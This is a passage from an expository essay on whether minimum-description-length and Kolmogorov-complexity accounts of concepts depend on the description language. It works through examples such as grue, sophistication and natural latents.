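Most of those examples would be repeats. It takes about 15 random draws, on average, to see all six numbers. After that, the learner has seen every member of the concept, and further examples are evidence only because random draws from the 50 numbers that another program accepts would be unlikely to keep producing the same six.

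If the program never repeated a number, the learner could see only six examples of "powers of two". Together they would favour that concept over "even numbers" by a factor of 15,890,700, the number of ways to choose six numbers from 50. That is just under 24 bits, so the examples could never overcome a 200-bit disadvantage. When a concept has few members and the learner can meet each one only once, there may not be enough data to outweigh the choice of language.

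The concept "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which Tenenbaum mentions as logically possible but psychologically implausible, fits the four examples better than "powers of two" does. It has only four members, so it gains log₂(6/4), or about 0.58 bits, per example over "powers of two". After four examples it is 2.3 bits ahead on the data, so "powers of two" stays ahead overall only if stating the exceptions takes more bits than that. If it takes 12 bits, "powers of two" stays ahead for 20 examples that include neither 4 nor 32, and falls behind at the 21st. In a language with a short word for the set {2, 8, 16, 64}, the concept with exceptions would be ahead from the first example. The same four numbers can therefore settle one comparison in any language where the initial advantage is under 12 bits, but the result of this comparison depends on the language.

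### Details of syntax

In *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length*, Grünwald (2000) argued that statisticians cannot use Kolmogorov complexity directly because it cannot be computed and because many realistic data sets are so small that the invariance theorem "does not say much" about them. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), he added that with so little data, idealized minimum description length, the version that measures descriptions by their shortest programs, may choose a hypothesis because of arbitrary details of the programming language's syntax.

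One of his own examples can show how this happens. He takes a sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 and prints it with a short program in a language similar to Pascal:

`for i = 1 to 2500; print '0001'; next; halt`

For a sequence this long, the program with a loop is far shorter than one that spells out all 10,000 digits. The loop adds 22 characters, counting spaces, and saves four digits for every repetition after the first, so it shortens the program only from the seventh repetition on. In a second language that differs only in how it writes "repeat", `print '0001'*7` prints 0001 seven times. The repetition sign and the number add only two characters, so describing the pattern gives a shorter program from the second repetition on. Given 0001 five times in a row, a person who chose the shorter program would copy out 20 digits in the first language and describe a repeating pattern in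 the second.

Grünwald traces the difficulty to the model part of a two-part code. He sees only one reasonable way to encode the data once a hypothesis assigns them probabilities, but no similarly natural way to encode the hypothesis itself. Its description length "can be very large under one code, but quite short under another", and he warns that the procedure is in danger of becoming arbitrary.

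His practical answer is to give up universal languages and use a narrower description method, such as a code for polynomials, which a statistician can choose based on what is already known about the problem. Later, refined codes also avoid stating any single hypothesis. The narrower method makes description lengths computable but misses some regularities. That trade-off is sensible for a statistician who wants to fit a good curve to some points. But it weakens the compression account of abstraction, because whether a concept belongs to the shortest description depends explicitly on a code that somebody chose for the purpose.

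### When does a new concept pay for itself?

So far the learner has had two concepts to choose between. A learner can also ask whether to have a concept at all, since the alternative is to list each item's properties separately. If a concept costs k bits to state and saves s bits per instance, its break-even count is

n = k/s,

and it shortens the record only when there are more instances than that.

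Recording an avocado on the market stall might take four bits for each of its four properties, or 16 bits in total. With a concept for avocados, the record only has to mark the fruit as an avocado. If the mark takes four bits, the concept saves 12 bits per avocado.

Now suppose the concept takes 60 bits to define in one language and 260 in another. Each avocado described with it saves 12 bits, so the concept starts to shorten the record at the sixth avocado in the first language and at the 22nd in the second. After ten avocados it has saved 120 bits, so including it makes the record 60 bits shorter in the first language and 140 bits longer in the second. Learners who minimise total length will therefore keep the concept if they use the first language and drop it if they use the second, even though they have seen the same ten avocados and agree about how well the concept describes them. If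 a real kind is one that belongs to a shortest description, they disagree about whether avocados are a real kind.

The two learners would agree if they had seen five avocados or fewer, since neither would have any use for the concept, and again from the 22nd avocado, when both would. They disagree over a longer stretch when avocados are rarer. A four-bit mark suits a stall where one item in 16 is an avocado. If only one item in 1,000 is an avocado, an efficient mark takes about ten bits, and the concept saves only six bits each time (ignoring the tiny amount that the new mark adds to the description of every other item). The concept then shortens the total description from the 11th avocado in the first language and the 44th in the second. A learner using the second language would need to look at about 44,000 items to reach that point, compared with about 350 on the original stall.

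The same kind of count is used to study how children learn language. English speakers can say "give the library a book" or "give a book to the library", but with "donate" only the second pattern is correct. *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition* (Hsu and Chater, 2010) discusses how children could learn such exceptions to seemingly general rules. Earlier work had shown that a learner who minimises description length will get them right in the limit. Hsu and Chater developed a way to estimate how much language a learner must encounter to learn a particular restriction.

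As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the general rule makes the two patterns equally likely. Each sentence with "donate" then needs one bit to specify its pattern, and a special rule for "donate" would save that bit. The special rule shortens the total description from the 51st sentence onward if it takes 50 bits to state, or from the 101st if it takes 100. A child who hears the verb 70 times has heard enough to justify the rule at 50 bits but not at 100, and the linguist's notation for the grammar could account for the whole difference.

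### Green and grue

The best-known case in which switching languages reverses a ranking by simplicity is older than the invariance theorem. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an object as grue if it has already been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the next emerald.

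Goodman answered the natural objection that "green" is simpler than "grue" by arguing that simplicity depends on the vocabulary. In the version given in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), grue things are green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and bleen things are the reverse. A speaker who had only the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to express "all emeralds are green" as "all emeralds are grue before 1 January 2030, and then bleen afterwards". To that speaker, "all emeralds are grue" looks like the simpler hypothesis. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the riddle among the open problems for Solomonoff's theory of induction because of this dependence on vocabulary.

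The essay of 2011 compares the grue speaker to a programmer whose language has no multiplication, only the function

F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

The programmer can still multiply, because xy equals (F(x, y) + F(x, x) − 33x + y)/2. But in this language F is a basic operation, and multiplication has to be written as a complicated formula.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies the riddle to universal machines. A learner has seen ten zeros and wants to predict the next digit. A Python program can print zeros forever in two lines, while Neth's program for ten zeros followed by ones takes six, so continued zeros are simpler in Python. The order is reversed on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, such as one that runs Python programs but flips every digit of the output after the tenth. On that machine, the two-line program prints ten zeros followed by ones, and the six-line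 program prints zeros forever.

Giving a million-bit random string a short program required an enormous constant between the languages. Here each language can simulate the other with one short routine that flips the digits after the tenth, so both constants are small. They are still large enough to reverse the ranking because the two programs differ only slightly in length.

Before 2030, green and grue predict the same colour for every emerald, as Goodman intended, so d is zero and no number of emeralds can outweigh the choice of language. After that date, the hypotheses disagree and the evidence would accumulate quickly. If observers misreported the colour once in 100 times, each report of a green emerald would favour "green" by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, and five reports would overcome an initial advantage of 30 bits for "grue".

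Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, thinks that the riddle adds less to the old problem of induction than Goodman believed. Goodman's argument needs a perfect symmetry between the two pairs of words, so that any evidence for the ordinary prediction supports the other one equally. Norton argues that relying on this symmetry defeats the argument's claim to novelty, and he associates the symmetry with contrived circumstances. He may be right about Goodman, but a compression account faces a problem even without perfect symmetry. The problem arises whenever some acceptable language gives "grue" the shorter description and the data have not yet made up the difference.

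### Do different languages agree in the end?

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory reply that learners who start with different machines will eventually make the same predictions. Neth sets out the theorem behind this reply. Solomonoff's predictor uses algorithmic probability, which depends on the machine, but by the invariance theorem each machine gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that another machine gives it. Anything with positive probability under one machine therefore has positive probability under the other, and this is enough for their predictions to converge as the data grow, except in cases that have probability zero under both.

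The theorem does not specify an amount of data after which the choice of language stops mattering. Neth points out that the choice of machine still matters in the short run, and that convergence gives us no reason to prefer "green" to "grue" after any finite number of emeralds.

It also applies only to Solomonoff's exact predictors, which no computer can run. Anyone making predictions has to use a computable approximation, and Neth draws on an argument about computable predictors that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence whose next digit is 1 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

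Every computable predictor has a blind spot of this kind, but the blind spots can differ. If one approximation rules out a sequence that another allows, the convergence theorem no longer applies, and the two may disagree forever. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart that one of them must give positive probability to their moving towards complete disagreement as they learn from the same data. The threshold for two fixed concepts is unaffected, provided that d stays above zero. But a learner who uses a computable method to search for patterns of every kind has no guarantee that more data will eventually outweigh the choice of language.

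In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) concludes from a generalised version of Putnam's argument that there is no universal prior. A prior expresses the learner's inductive assumptions, which on this view nobody can justify in an absolute sense.

### The constant is only an upper limit

The constant c bounds the worst case over all strings, so a change of language could alter the difference in length between two particular concepts by far less. This is likely for closely related concepts, because much of what lengthens one description will lengthen the other. A language that needs long descriptions for whole numbers will lengthen both "powers of two" and "even numbers", and the extra length they share cancels when we subtract one from the other. I think this often happens. Even so, green and grue have almost everything in common, and a small change in what remains is enough to reverse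 which one has the shorter description.

The theorem cannot show that the change is small. If two languages differ by at most 1,000 bits on every string, they could differ by three bits on "avocado" or by 900. The theorem also cannot show that the verdict will change. To find out whether it will, we have to compare the program lengths in both languages, and no general method can show that the shortest known program for B is the shortest possible.

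But B's complexity cannot be negative, so its initial advantage on V is at most K_V(A), which is at most the length of any V-program for A. If someone writes a 100-bit program for "powers of two" on V, 33 examples are certain to put that concept ahead of "even numbers" on V, however short V's description of "even numbers" is. This guarantee requires far fewer examples than the thousands we would estimate from the length of an interpreter, and it doesn't use the invariance theorem.

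The guarantee requires an actual program for the concept in each language considered. Such a program is easy to write for the powers of two, but one for "avocado" would have to assign probabilities to everything a person might record about an avocado. The figures of 60 and 260 bits in the example above are only guesses at how long that program might be.

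## Does the split of data into concept and noise survive a change of language?

So far, the learners have compared candidates that someone else supplied, such as "avocado" and "dark fruit from this tree". A compression account of abstraction must also determine where the concept, or model part, ends and the noise begins. When the language changes, the invariance theorem keeps the total length of the description within a constant, but it puts no such limit on how that length is divided between concept and noise. Two languages could both describe a record in about 1,000 bits, with 900 bits of concept in one and 20 in the other.

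### Reading the model part off a string

In talks in 1973 and 1974, Kolmogorov proposed a way to split data into concept and noise. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs the talks from a short abstract, a photograph of the blackboard and other people's accounts. In his version, a model is a finite set S of strings that includes the data x. The two-part code first describes S, which takes K(S) bits, and then gives the position of x in a list of the members of S, which takes log₂|S| bits. For the concept "avocado", S would be the set of all records that an avocado could produce, and the position would identify the record of one particular fruit.

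Kolmogorov's *structure function* gives the size of the smallest set that contains x and takes at most k bits to state:

h_x(k) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ k }

Take a string of 200 bits whose first half comes from coin tosses and whose second half is all zeros. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) use a string of this kind in *Algorithmic statistics* as an example of data between pure order and pure chance. Suppose that stating "any 200-bit string" takes 10 bits and adding "whose second half is all zeros" takes another 10.

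| Model | Bits to state it | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 200-bit string | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Second half all zeros | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| The same, with the first 40 tosses fixed | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| This string only | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Between k = 10 and k = 20 the structure function falls from 200 to 100, because ten more bits are enough to state the pattern of zeros. After that, every extra bit in the model saves exactly one bit on the position, since it only moves the result of a coin toss from the position to the model. The model part ends where this one-for-one exchange begins, at 20 bits. Kolmogorov called data "positively" random if their structure function reaches this stage at a small k.

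The last three models in the table all reach the shortest total. Statisticians call such a model a *sufficient statistic*, and the one that takes the fewest bits to state is the *algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic*. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi developed the theory of these models in *Algorithmic Statistics* because they wanted a measure of how a model relates to its data that was as absolute as Kolmogorov complexity is for a single object.

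*Sophistication* is the length of this smallest model. Moshe Koppel, who introduced the term with Henri Atlan, described it as the least amount of planning that must have gone into producing the string. A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses both need little planning, so both have low sophistication. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* (2006) gives the example of a series of planetary observations, in which the model contains the laws of gravity and the noise is the measurement error. According to *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), an attraction of the definition is that it determines the smoothing, so no researcher has to decide beforehand which details to ignore. This also makes it attractive as an account of concepts.

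### How much depends on the tolerance?

A two-part description usually needs a few extra bits to tell the machine how to combine its parts. If the definition insisted on the shortest possible total, those few bits could disqualify a good model. Most versions therefore allow a tolerance of t bits:

soph_t(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + t }

The tolerance t differs between authors. Thomas Cover's account of Kolmogorov's definition has t = 0, while Vitányi requires equality up to an unspecified constant. Koppel made the tolerance explicit, as does *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013). In both, the model is a program that halts on every input, rather than a set, and the data part is the input that makes the program print x.

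For the string in the table, sophistication is 20 bits at every tolerance below 90. At 90, "any 200-bit string" qualifies, and sophistication drops to 10. The pattern of zeros shortens the total description by 90 bits, so it counts as structure only when the tolerance is below 90.

This drop is harmless, but Antunes and colleagues prove that others are enormous. For some constant e and any sufficiently large t, there are infinitely many strings x for which

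soph_t(x) − soph_{t + e·log t}(x) ≥ ¾|x|.

The increase in tolerance is a fixed number of bits, but the strings can be arbitrarily long. For some strings of more than a million bits, this small increase removes more than 750,000 bits from the model part.

To construct such a string, choose a large number k, list all strings slightly longer than k bits, and run all programs in parallel. If a program shorter than k − t bits prints a string on the list, cross out that string. Once such a program has halted on every input that keeps the combined length of program and input below k bits, cross out everything it printed on those inputs. This never removes the whole list, so let x be the first string that survives.

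No small model can describe x in fewer than k bits, because the procedure would have crossed x out. Yet x has a program of about k − t bits. The crossing-out happens in fewer than 2^(k−t+1) batches, so a number of about k − t bits can record how many times the first surviving string changed. A program that contains this number can repeat the procedure, stop after the last change and print x. The best description is therefore about t bits shorter than any description with a small model. If the tolerance is slightly less than t, only a model of nearly k bits qualifies, but a model of about k/8 bits is enough if the tolerance is slightly more.

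Such a string looks like coin tosses, but an extremely long computation can compress it by t bits. Bauwens's *m-sophistication* describes similar strings for a related measure, where changing the tolerance by a constant changes the value for an n-bit string by n − 4 log₂ n bits. The string counts as nearly all structure if the tolerance is too small to ignore those t bits, and as nearly all noise if it is large enough.

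### From tolerance to language

Charles Bennett noticed in 1988 that a change of machine could have a similar effect. He first tried to define the amount of computation behind a string as the running time of its shortest program. Semenov and colleagues quote his objection to this definition. If the shortest program is only a few bits shorter than a much faster one, a slight change in the string can reverse their order and drastically change the running time. Translating the programs for another universal machine can do the same.

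We can work out the effect on sophistication. Suppose a model and its data describe x on machine U in at most t bits more than K_U(x). As before, let c′ be the length of an interpreter for U on V, and c the length of an interpreter for V on U. With the interpreter in front, the model also works on V and is c′ bits longer. The shortest program for x, however, may be up to c bits shorter on V than on U. The description is therefore within t + c + c′ bits of the minimum on V, which gives

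soph^V_{t+c+c′}(x) ≤ soph^U_t(x) + c′.

Antunes and colleagues prove an inequality of this form for Bennett's measure, converted from running time into bits. Exchanging U and V gives a limit in the other direction. Together, the two inequalities place the sophistication of x on V between two values on U:

soph^U_{t+c+c′}(x) − c ≤ soph^V_t(x) ≤ soph^U_{t−c−c′}(x) + c′

Changing the language therefore acts like changing the tolerance by up to c + c′ bits in either direction and slightly changing the length of the model.

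Suppose c and c′ are both 15 bits, and we measure the 200-bit string at a tolerance of 40. Its sophistication on U is 20 bits at tolerances of both 10 and 70, so its sophistication on V must be between 5 and 35 bits. If both constants are 100 bits, the tolerances on U become −160 and 240. No model qualifies at −160, so there is no upper limit, and the lower limit is negative, so the inequalities don't constrain the sophistication on V.

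For a string built by crossing out, even small constants may be too large. If its sophistication drops sharply near a tolerance of 1,000 bits and we measure it at 980, then with constants that add up to 50 bits, the string's model length on V could be almost anything between the two extremes. The inequalities do not prove that this happens. The theorem of Antunes and colleagues compares two tolerances on a single machine, so it does not show that translating from Python into LISP would turn the structure of any particular string into noise.

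It also doesn't follow that ordinary data behave this way. The strings in the proof can be shortened by about t bits, and by the counting argument from the beginning, coin tosses almost never produce such strings. Vereshchagin and Shen show more generally that if x is picked at random from a set S, then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−b), describing x takes at least log₂|S| − b bits even for a machine that already has S. K(x) must then be at least about that large too, so S qualifies at a tolerance of about K(S) + b.

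Suppose S takes 60 bits to state on U, and V needs a 1,000-bit interpreter for U, so that S takes at most 1,060 bits on V. With b = 10, more than 99.9 percent of the strings in S have a sophistication of at most 1,060 bits on V, provided the tolerance is slightly larger than 1,060 bits. That bound is about 0.1 percent of the length of a million-bit recording.

Strings with high sophistication exist, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that nobody can give a proven example. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem rules out proving that any specific string has sophistication above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

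So the dramatic collapse is probably rare in practice, but concepts with little data face a milder problem that is harder to avoid. In the market stall example, in one language, the concept "avocado" made the record of ten avocados 60 bits shorter than a plain list. The plain list has a smaller model part, so it replaces the concept unless the tolerance is below 60 bits. But the upper limit on sophistication in another language applies only if the tolerance is at least c + c′, which for practical languages could be hundreds or tens of thousands of bits. No tolerance meets both conditions until the concept saves more than c + c′ bits.

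### Models that take over

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, use "sophistication" for any measure that counts only the structure in a string. They argue that many existing definitions of it are unsound, even for ordinary strings. In their slides, *The problem of Sophistication*, they require such a measure to capture structure, have no upper limit, and stay almost the same when the universal machine changes. Without this last property, they argue, it would be an arbitrary function of the data rather than a property of them.

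The simplest definition takes the model to be the prefix that tells a universal machine which machine to imitate, and counts its bits. This fails because a universal machine can require needlessly long prefixes. Bloem and colleagues describe one that imitates machine number i only after reading 2^i zeros. The prefix for a machine that normally takes 400 bits to describe would then need more storage than the observable universe provides. Measuring the model by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(S), removes this problem. Changing the language then alters each model's length by at most a constant, although that can still move models into or out of the set that meets the tolerance.

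Their first main problem is underfitting, in which too much information ends up in the data part. If any program can be a model, the universal machine itself can be one. Its data part is then the shortest program for x, so the total is K(x) plus the fixed length of the universal machine's description. Once the tolerance exceeds that length, this same short model works for every string. Vitányi had already proved that sophistication is then zero for all data, up to a constant. He concluded that models must halt on every input, which a universal machine does not.

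Bloem and colleagues reply that this requirement is easy to satisfy without solving the problem. They have the universal machine stop each program after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no program with a sensible running time would reach the limit. The machine then halts on every input, yet it still runs the shortest useful program for almost any normal string. They say that on some reference machines this model is always the one selected for normal strings. The account would then have a single concept, "whatever a computer can produce within the step limit", and "avocado" would be part of the noise.

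This doesn't require a strange reference machine if the tolerance is large enough. John Tromp's universal program in combinatory logic took 425 bits, and adding a clock would make it somewhat longer. At any tolerance above the length of the combined program, no normal string in that language has a model part longer than that program. A tolerance of a few dozen bits would exclude this program, but would leave the measure open to overfitting.

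Overfitting is the opposite problem, in which the model includes the noise. The set that contains only x is always a possible model, and stating it takes about K(x) bits. Earlier authors did not worry about overfitting because sophistication selects the smallest qualifying model, and they expected a smaller one to qualify. Bloem and colleagues found that on some universal machines, the one-member set beats every other model by as many bits as the machine's designer chooses.

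One such machine, V, reads any program that begins with 0 as a description, in U's language, of a set and a position in it, and returns the set that contains only the string at that position. For any other result, the program must begin with a particular 1,000-bit codeword, followed by an ordinary program for U. On V, "second half all zeros" takes 1,020 bits to state, and the two-part description of the 200-bit string takes 1,120. The set that contains only that string takes 121 bits, plus a few to combine the parts. If we measure the tolerance from the shortest two-part description, the whole string becomes the model at any tolerance up to almost 1,000 bits. V is still additively optimal, because no program needs more than 1,000 extra bits.

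On this machine every record would be a concept of its own, and the learner could never treat two avocados as examples of one kind. Sophistication either equals Kolmogorov complexity on every machine, and so measures nothing new, or equals it on only some machines, and so depends on the machine. Bloem and colleagues conclude that an objective measure of sophistication may be impossible. They call their broader arguments for this informal, and say in their slides that they would be happy to be proved wrong.

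A defender could reply, as with the earlier rigged machines, that nobody would choose V. But that reply doesn't apply to the time-limited universal model, which works in ordinary languages whenever the tolerance is large enough.

### What does stay the same?

Koppel and Atlan (1991) made the opposite claim in their title, *An almost machine-independent theory of program-length complexity, sophistication, and induction*, but Koppel's *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* deals with infinite strings, for which a fixed number of bits is a negligible share of the data. Koppel describes the model as the "projectible part" of the minimal description, a word Goodman had used for predicates such as "green", which we can extend from past cases to new ones. Koppel also required a description of a string to describe all its beginnings, which suits a record that keeps growing. But a record of two avocados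 might never grow enough for the constant to become negligible.

"Almost machine-independent" is also right for finite strings in one sense. If we plot sophistication against all tolerances instead of fixing one, the inequalities above show that changing the language moves the curve by at most c + c′ bits sideways and by at most the larger of c and c′ up or down. A steep drop in the curve may shift a little, but it does not disappear. Antunes and colleagues therefore treat the sophistication of a string as a function, not a single number. The compression account, however, needs one concept from each record, so we must choose a point on the curve.

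Algorithmic statistics, the theory built on Kolmogorov's structure function, has further theorems of this kind. Its models can be finite sets, computable probability distributions or programs that always halt, and the resulting curves agree to within a logarithmic term. Vitányi takes this agreement as evidence that the separation of structure from noise is not trivial. According to Antunes and colleagues, the agreement extends to effective complexity, a measure proposed by the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, and to Bennett's running time after conversion into bits. Several researchers started from different ideas and arrived at nearly the same curve, which is good evidence that they found something real. But *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) shows that sophistication and Bennett's measure no longer agree when both are taken relative to a second string, as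 they would be for a learner with background knowledge.

These theorems compare kinds of model within one description language, so they do not answer the objections about machines. Neither does a result in *m-sophistication*. Bauwens shows that his measure grows by at most about twice its own logarithm when one replaces the universal probability distribution in its definition. But this distribution only determines how long programs may run, and Bauwens still measures their lengths on one fixed machine.

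Lance Fortnow and Luís Antunes proposed a more stable measure called coarse sophistication, the smallest value of soph_t(x) + t over all tolerances t. Because each extra bit of tolerance adds a bit to the sum, a sharp drop in soph_t(x) at some tolerance can no longer produce a large jump in the measure. The inequalities above imply that a change from U to V raises the value by at most c + 2c′. However, weighting tolerance equally with sophistication is a choice, and Antunes and colleagues note that slightly different weights can give drastically different values.

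Even a stable model length would not guarantee a stable concept, since two 60-bit models can be unrelated. Vitányi proves that no string has more than a fixed number of sufficient statistics, but does not specify that number. Antunes and colleagues explain that one can always compute a nearly smallest sufficient model of x from the first digits of the number of programs of length K(x) that eventually halt. In some cases, one can hardly regard this model as x with the noise removed. To address this, Nikolay Vereshchagin requires that a short program that always halts can compute the model from the data. This rules out some such models, but the resulting sophistication can be much larger.

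### Logarithms at three hundred bits

Most of these theorems hold only up to an error proportional to log n for a string of n bits. They rarely involve just one logarithm, so the error can be several times log₂ n. That is trivial for a million bits, where log₂ n is about 20, but it can matter for 300 bits, where log₂ n is about 8.2.

Stating the length n of a 300-bit string in a form that marks its own end takes up to log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, or about 14, plus a constant. A standard way to mark the end of a 60-bit model adds 2 log₂ 60, or about 12 bits, a fifth of the model's length. The term 4 log₂ n in Bauwens's result on instability is 33 bits. Antunes and colleagues write the error in their comparison of sophistication with Bennett's measure as e·log|x|, without giving a value for e. If e were 5, the theorem would allow the tolerance to differ by 41 bits and the model's length by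 another 41. A model of 60 bits under one definition could then be as short as 19 bits or as long as 101 under the other.

| | 300 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 8 | 20 |
| log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n | 14 | 29 |
| 4 log₂ n | 33 | 80 |
| 4 log₂ n as a share of the string | 11% | 0.008% |

The notation also omits additive constants, which can be larger than the logarithms for short strings. In Chaitin's upper bound on the complexity of a 300-bit string, the logarithmic part is about 14 bits, while the constant is 441 bits, more than the length of the string.

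## Will two learners with different languages find the same rare concept?

Sophistication is a way to find the concept in a single string. A learner can instead compare several instances and keep what they have in common, which gives two learners with different languages another chance to agree. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, is that our world's low-level detail has small high-level summaries, and that these summaries are natural, meaning that many different minds learn to use roughly the same ones.

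Ordinary language gives the hypothesis some support. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. These are far too few to pick one grouping out of all the possible ones, so a baby must rule out nearly all the groupings before hearing the word. The groupings that remain must also be close to its parents', or the baby would attach the word to something else.

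### Two learners in a bar

Suppose a customer in a bar abroad and the bartender are both ideal learners who predict the world with Solomonoff's algorithmic probability. The customer points to an unfamiliar drink that someone else is having and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, and the customer says yes. The drink that arrives is what the customer expected.

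The order could have gone wrong if the bartender sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer sorted them by colour. A customer who pointed to a blue drink might then get a pink one of the same strength. One glass and one drawing are not enough for either learner to teach the other a system of categories, so they must have had nearly the same categories already. The theory of shortest descriptions does not explain this by itself, because it compares only the lengths of programs, not their contents. The customer and the bartender have to agree on the part of their programs that describes this kind of drink.

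One proposed explanation starts with a simplified case. Both learners have seen every drink in the bar in full detail and agree on where one drink ends and the next begins, so they have the same list of strings x₁, …, x_n, one for each drink. They also use the same machine. Each learner then looks for a string that contains everything that drinks of one kind share and nothing else.

### Everything shared and nothing else

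We call such a string Λ. A learner describes the drinks with Λ and a separate note φ_i for each drink, so that the machine prints x_i when it reads Λ and φ_i. Λ must meet two conditions.

- *Mediation*: Λ and all the notes together are within ε bits of the shortest description of this form for the whole collection.
- *Redundancy*: for each drink separately, Λ and φ_i are within ε bits of the shortest description of x_i alone.

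Mediation requires Λ to contain whatever two drinks share, since otherwise two notes would have to repeat it. But a Λ that recorded the entire bar would also satisfy mediation, with notes that gave only each drink's number. Redundancy excludes this extra information, because any bits in Λ that a particular drink does not need make the description of that drink too long. An empty Λ would satisfy redundancy alone, with notes that described each drink from scratch. A string that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

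For example, take two records that begin with the same 150 patternless bits, r, and then each continue with 500 patternless bits of their own. Ignoring a few bits of overhead, each record has complexity 650 and the two together have complexity 1,150. If Λ is r, the descriptions that use Λ match these lengths, with 650 bits for each record alone and 150 + 500 + 500 = 1,150 bits for both, so r is a natural latent.

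If Λ left out 30 bits, both notes would have to contain them. The joint description would grow to 120 + 530 + 530 = 1,180 bits, and mediation would fail by 30 bits. Adding 20 bits from the first record's own part to Λ would not lengthen the joint description, because the first note would shrink by 20 bits. But the second record would then take 670 bits to describe on its own, and redundancy would fail by 20 bits.

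Now suppose that the customer's Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and the bartender's Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits. The theorem says that

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(x) is the complexity of the whole collection and the O hides a constant factor. A short program can therefore compute the bartender's string from the customer's.

In the proof, mediation implies that once we know Λ, either drink gives almost no further information about the other. Redundancy implies that a short program can compute Λ′ from either drink. Since both drinks contain the information in Λ′, Λ must contain it too, apart from the errors. If each learner's string meets both conditions, the theorem applies in both directions, and a short program translates each string into the other.

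This would explain why the order succeeded. The bartender makes a new drink by combining Λ′ with fresh random detail. The customer can describe that drink almost optimally with Λ and a new note, so it looks like another drink of the same kind.

### Adding the cost of translation

So far both learners have used the same machine. We can apparently allow for different machines by adding the length of the program that simulates one on the other to ε and ε′, but for a concept with little content, this addition can make the guarantee vacuous.

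Suppose the customer uses U, the bartender uses V, and Λ′ and its notes describe each drink on V to within ε′ bits of the minimum. The same description on U is within ε′ + c + c′ bits of the minimum, where c + c′ is the number of bits simulation adds. The reasoning is the same as for the sophistication tolerance.

K(Λ′|Λ) also has an upper bound that holds for any two strings. A program can ignore Λ and print Λ′ from scratch, so K(Λ′|Λ) never exceeds K(Λ′) by more than a small constant. Once the theorem's error terms add up to K(Λ′), its bound is no more informative than this one and would hold even if the customer's and the bartender's concepts had nothing in common.

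Suppose that simulating one learner's language in the other's takes 400 bits and that the hidden factor is 1. If the drinks share 150 bits, the theorem guarantees nothing, because it allows up to 400 bits of Λ′ to be missing from Λ and Λ′ has only 150. If they share 20,000 bits, at most 400 can be missing, so the customer's concept must contain at least 98 percent of the bartender's.

A factor of 1 is probably too low. Wentworth and Lorell state the probabilistic version of the theorem with explicit constants, and in that version the redundancy error counts twice.

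| Shared content | Cost of 400 bits | The same, counted twice | Cost of 20,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 bits | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 1,000 bits | 60% | 20% | nothing |
| 4,000 bits | 90% | 80% | nothing |
| 20,000 bits | 98% | 96% | nothing |

The table gives the smallest share of the bartender's concept that the customer's must contain. It leaves out the learners' own errors and the logarithm, which would add perhaps 15 bits. The last column again assumes constants of 10,000 bits in each direction, which may be far more than the true values. At that size, the customer's concept is not guaranteed to contain any of the bartender's, even for the 20,000-bit concept.

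Learners can agree even when the guarantee is empty, but they can also disagree, as the two records that begin with r show. Suppose a machine V works like U except that its rules contain r, so any program can call up r with a short instruction. On V, each record has complexity of about 500 bits and the pair about 1,000, so an empty string meets both conditions. The customer finds a concept of 150 bits, while the bartender finds that the records have nothing in common worth stating. Simulating V on U takes only a little over 150 bits, nearly all of them to state r.

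The bartender's predictions would be no worse, because V makes a third record that begins with r just as easy to describe as the first two. But the bartender has no string that stands for the concept, because the concept is already part of the language. A compression account that looks for concepts in the data would miss it.

Even a strong guarantee ensures only that a short translation program exists, not that it is fast. Critics of the work on natural abstractions make a related point with one-way permutations, which are rearrangements that a computer can carry out easily but cannot reverse in a practical amount of time. The rearranged string contains all the information in the original, but someone who has only that string can do little with it. A short program can recover the original by trying every possibility, so the conditional complexity of the original given the rearranged string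 is close to zero. The customer and the bartender could have "isomorphic" concepts in this sense and still be unable to talk to each other.

### Are two instances enough?

The strength of the guarantee depends on how many bits the instances of a concept share. The number of instances enters the bound only through the logarithm of K(x), and the proof needs no more than two. If simulating one language in the other takes 400 bits, two detailed records that share 20,000 bits support a strong guarantee, while a thousand brief ones that share only 150 bits support none.

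When two instances share 20,000 bits, stating the common part once instead of twice saves 20,000 bits. In the earlier break-even count, each avocado saved only 12 bits, so it took several to offset the bits needed to state the concept.

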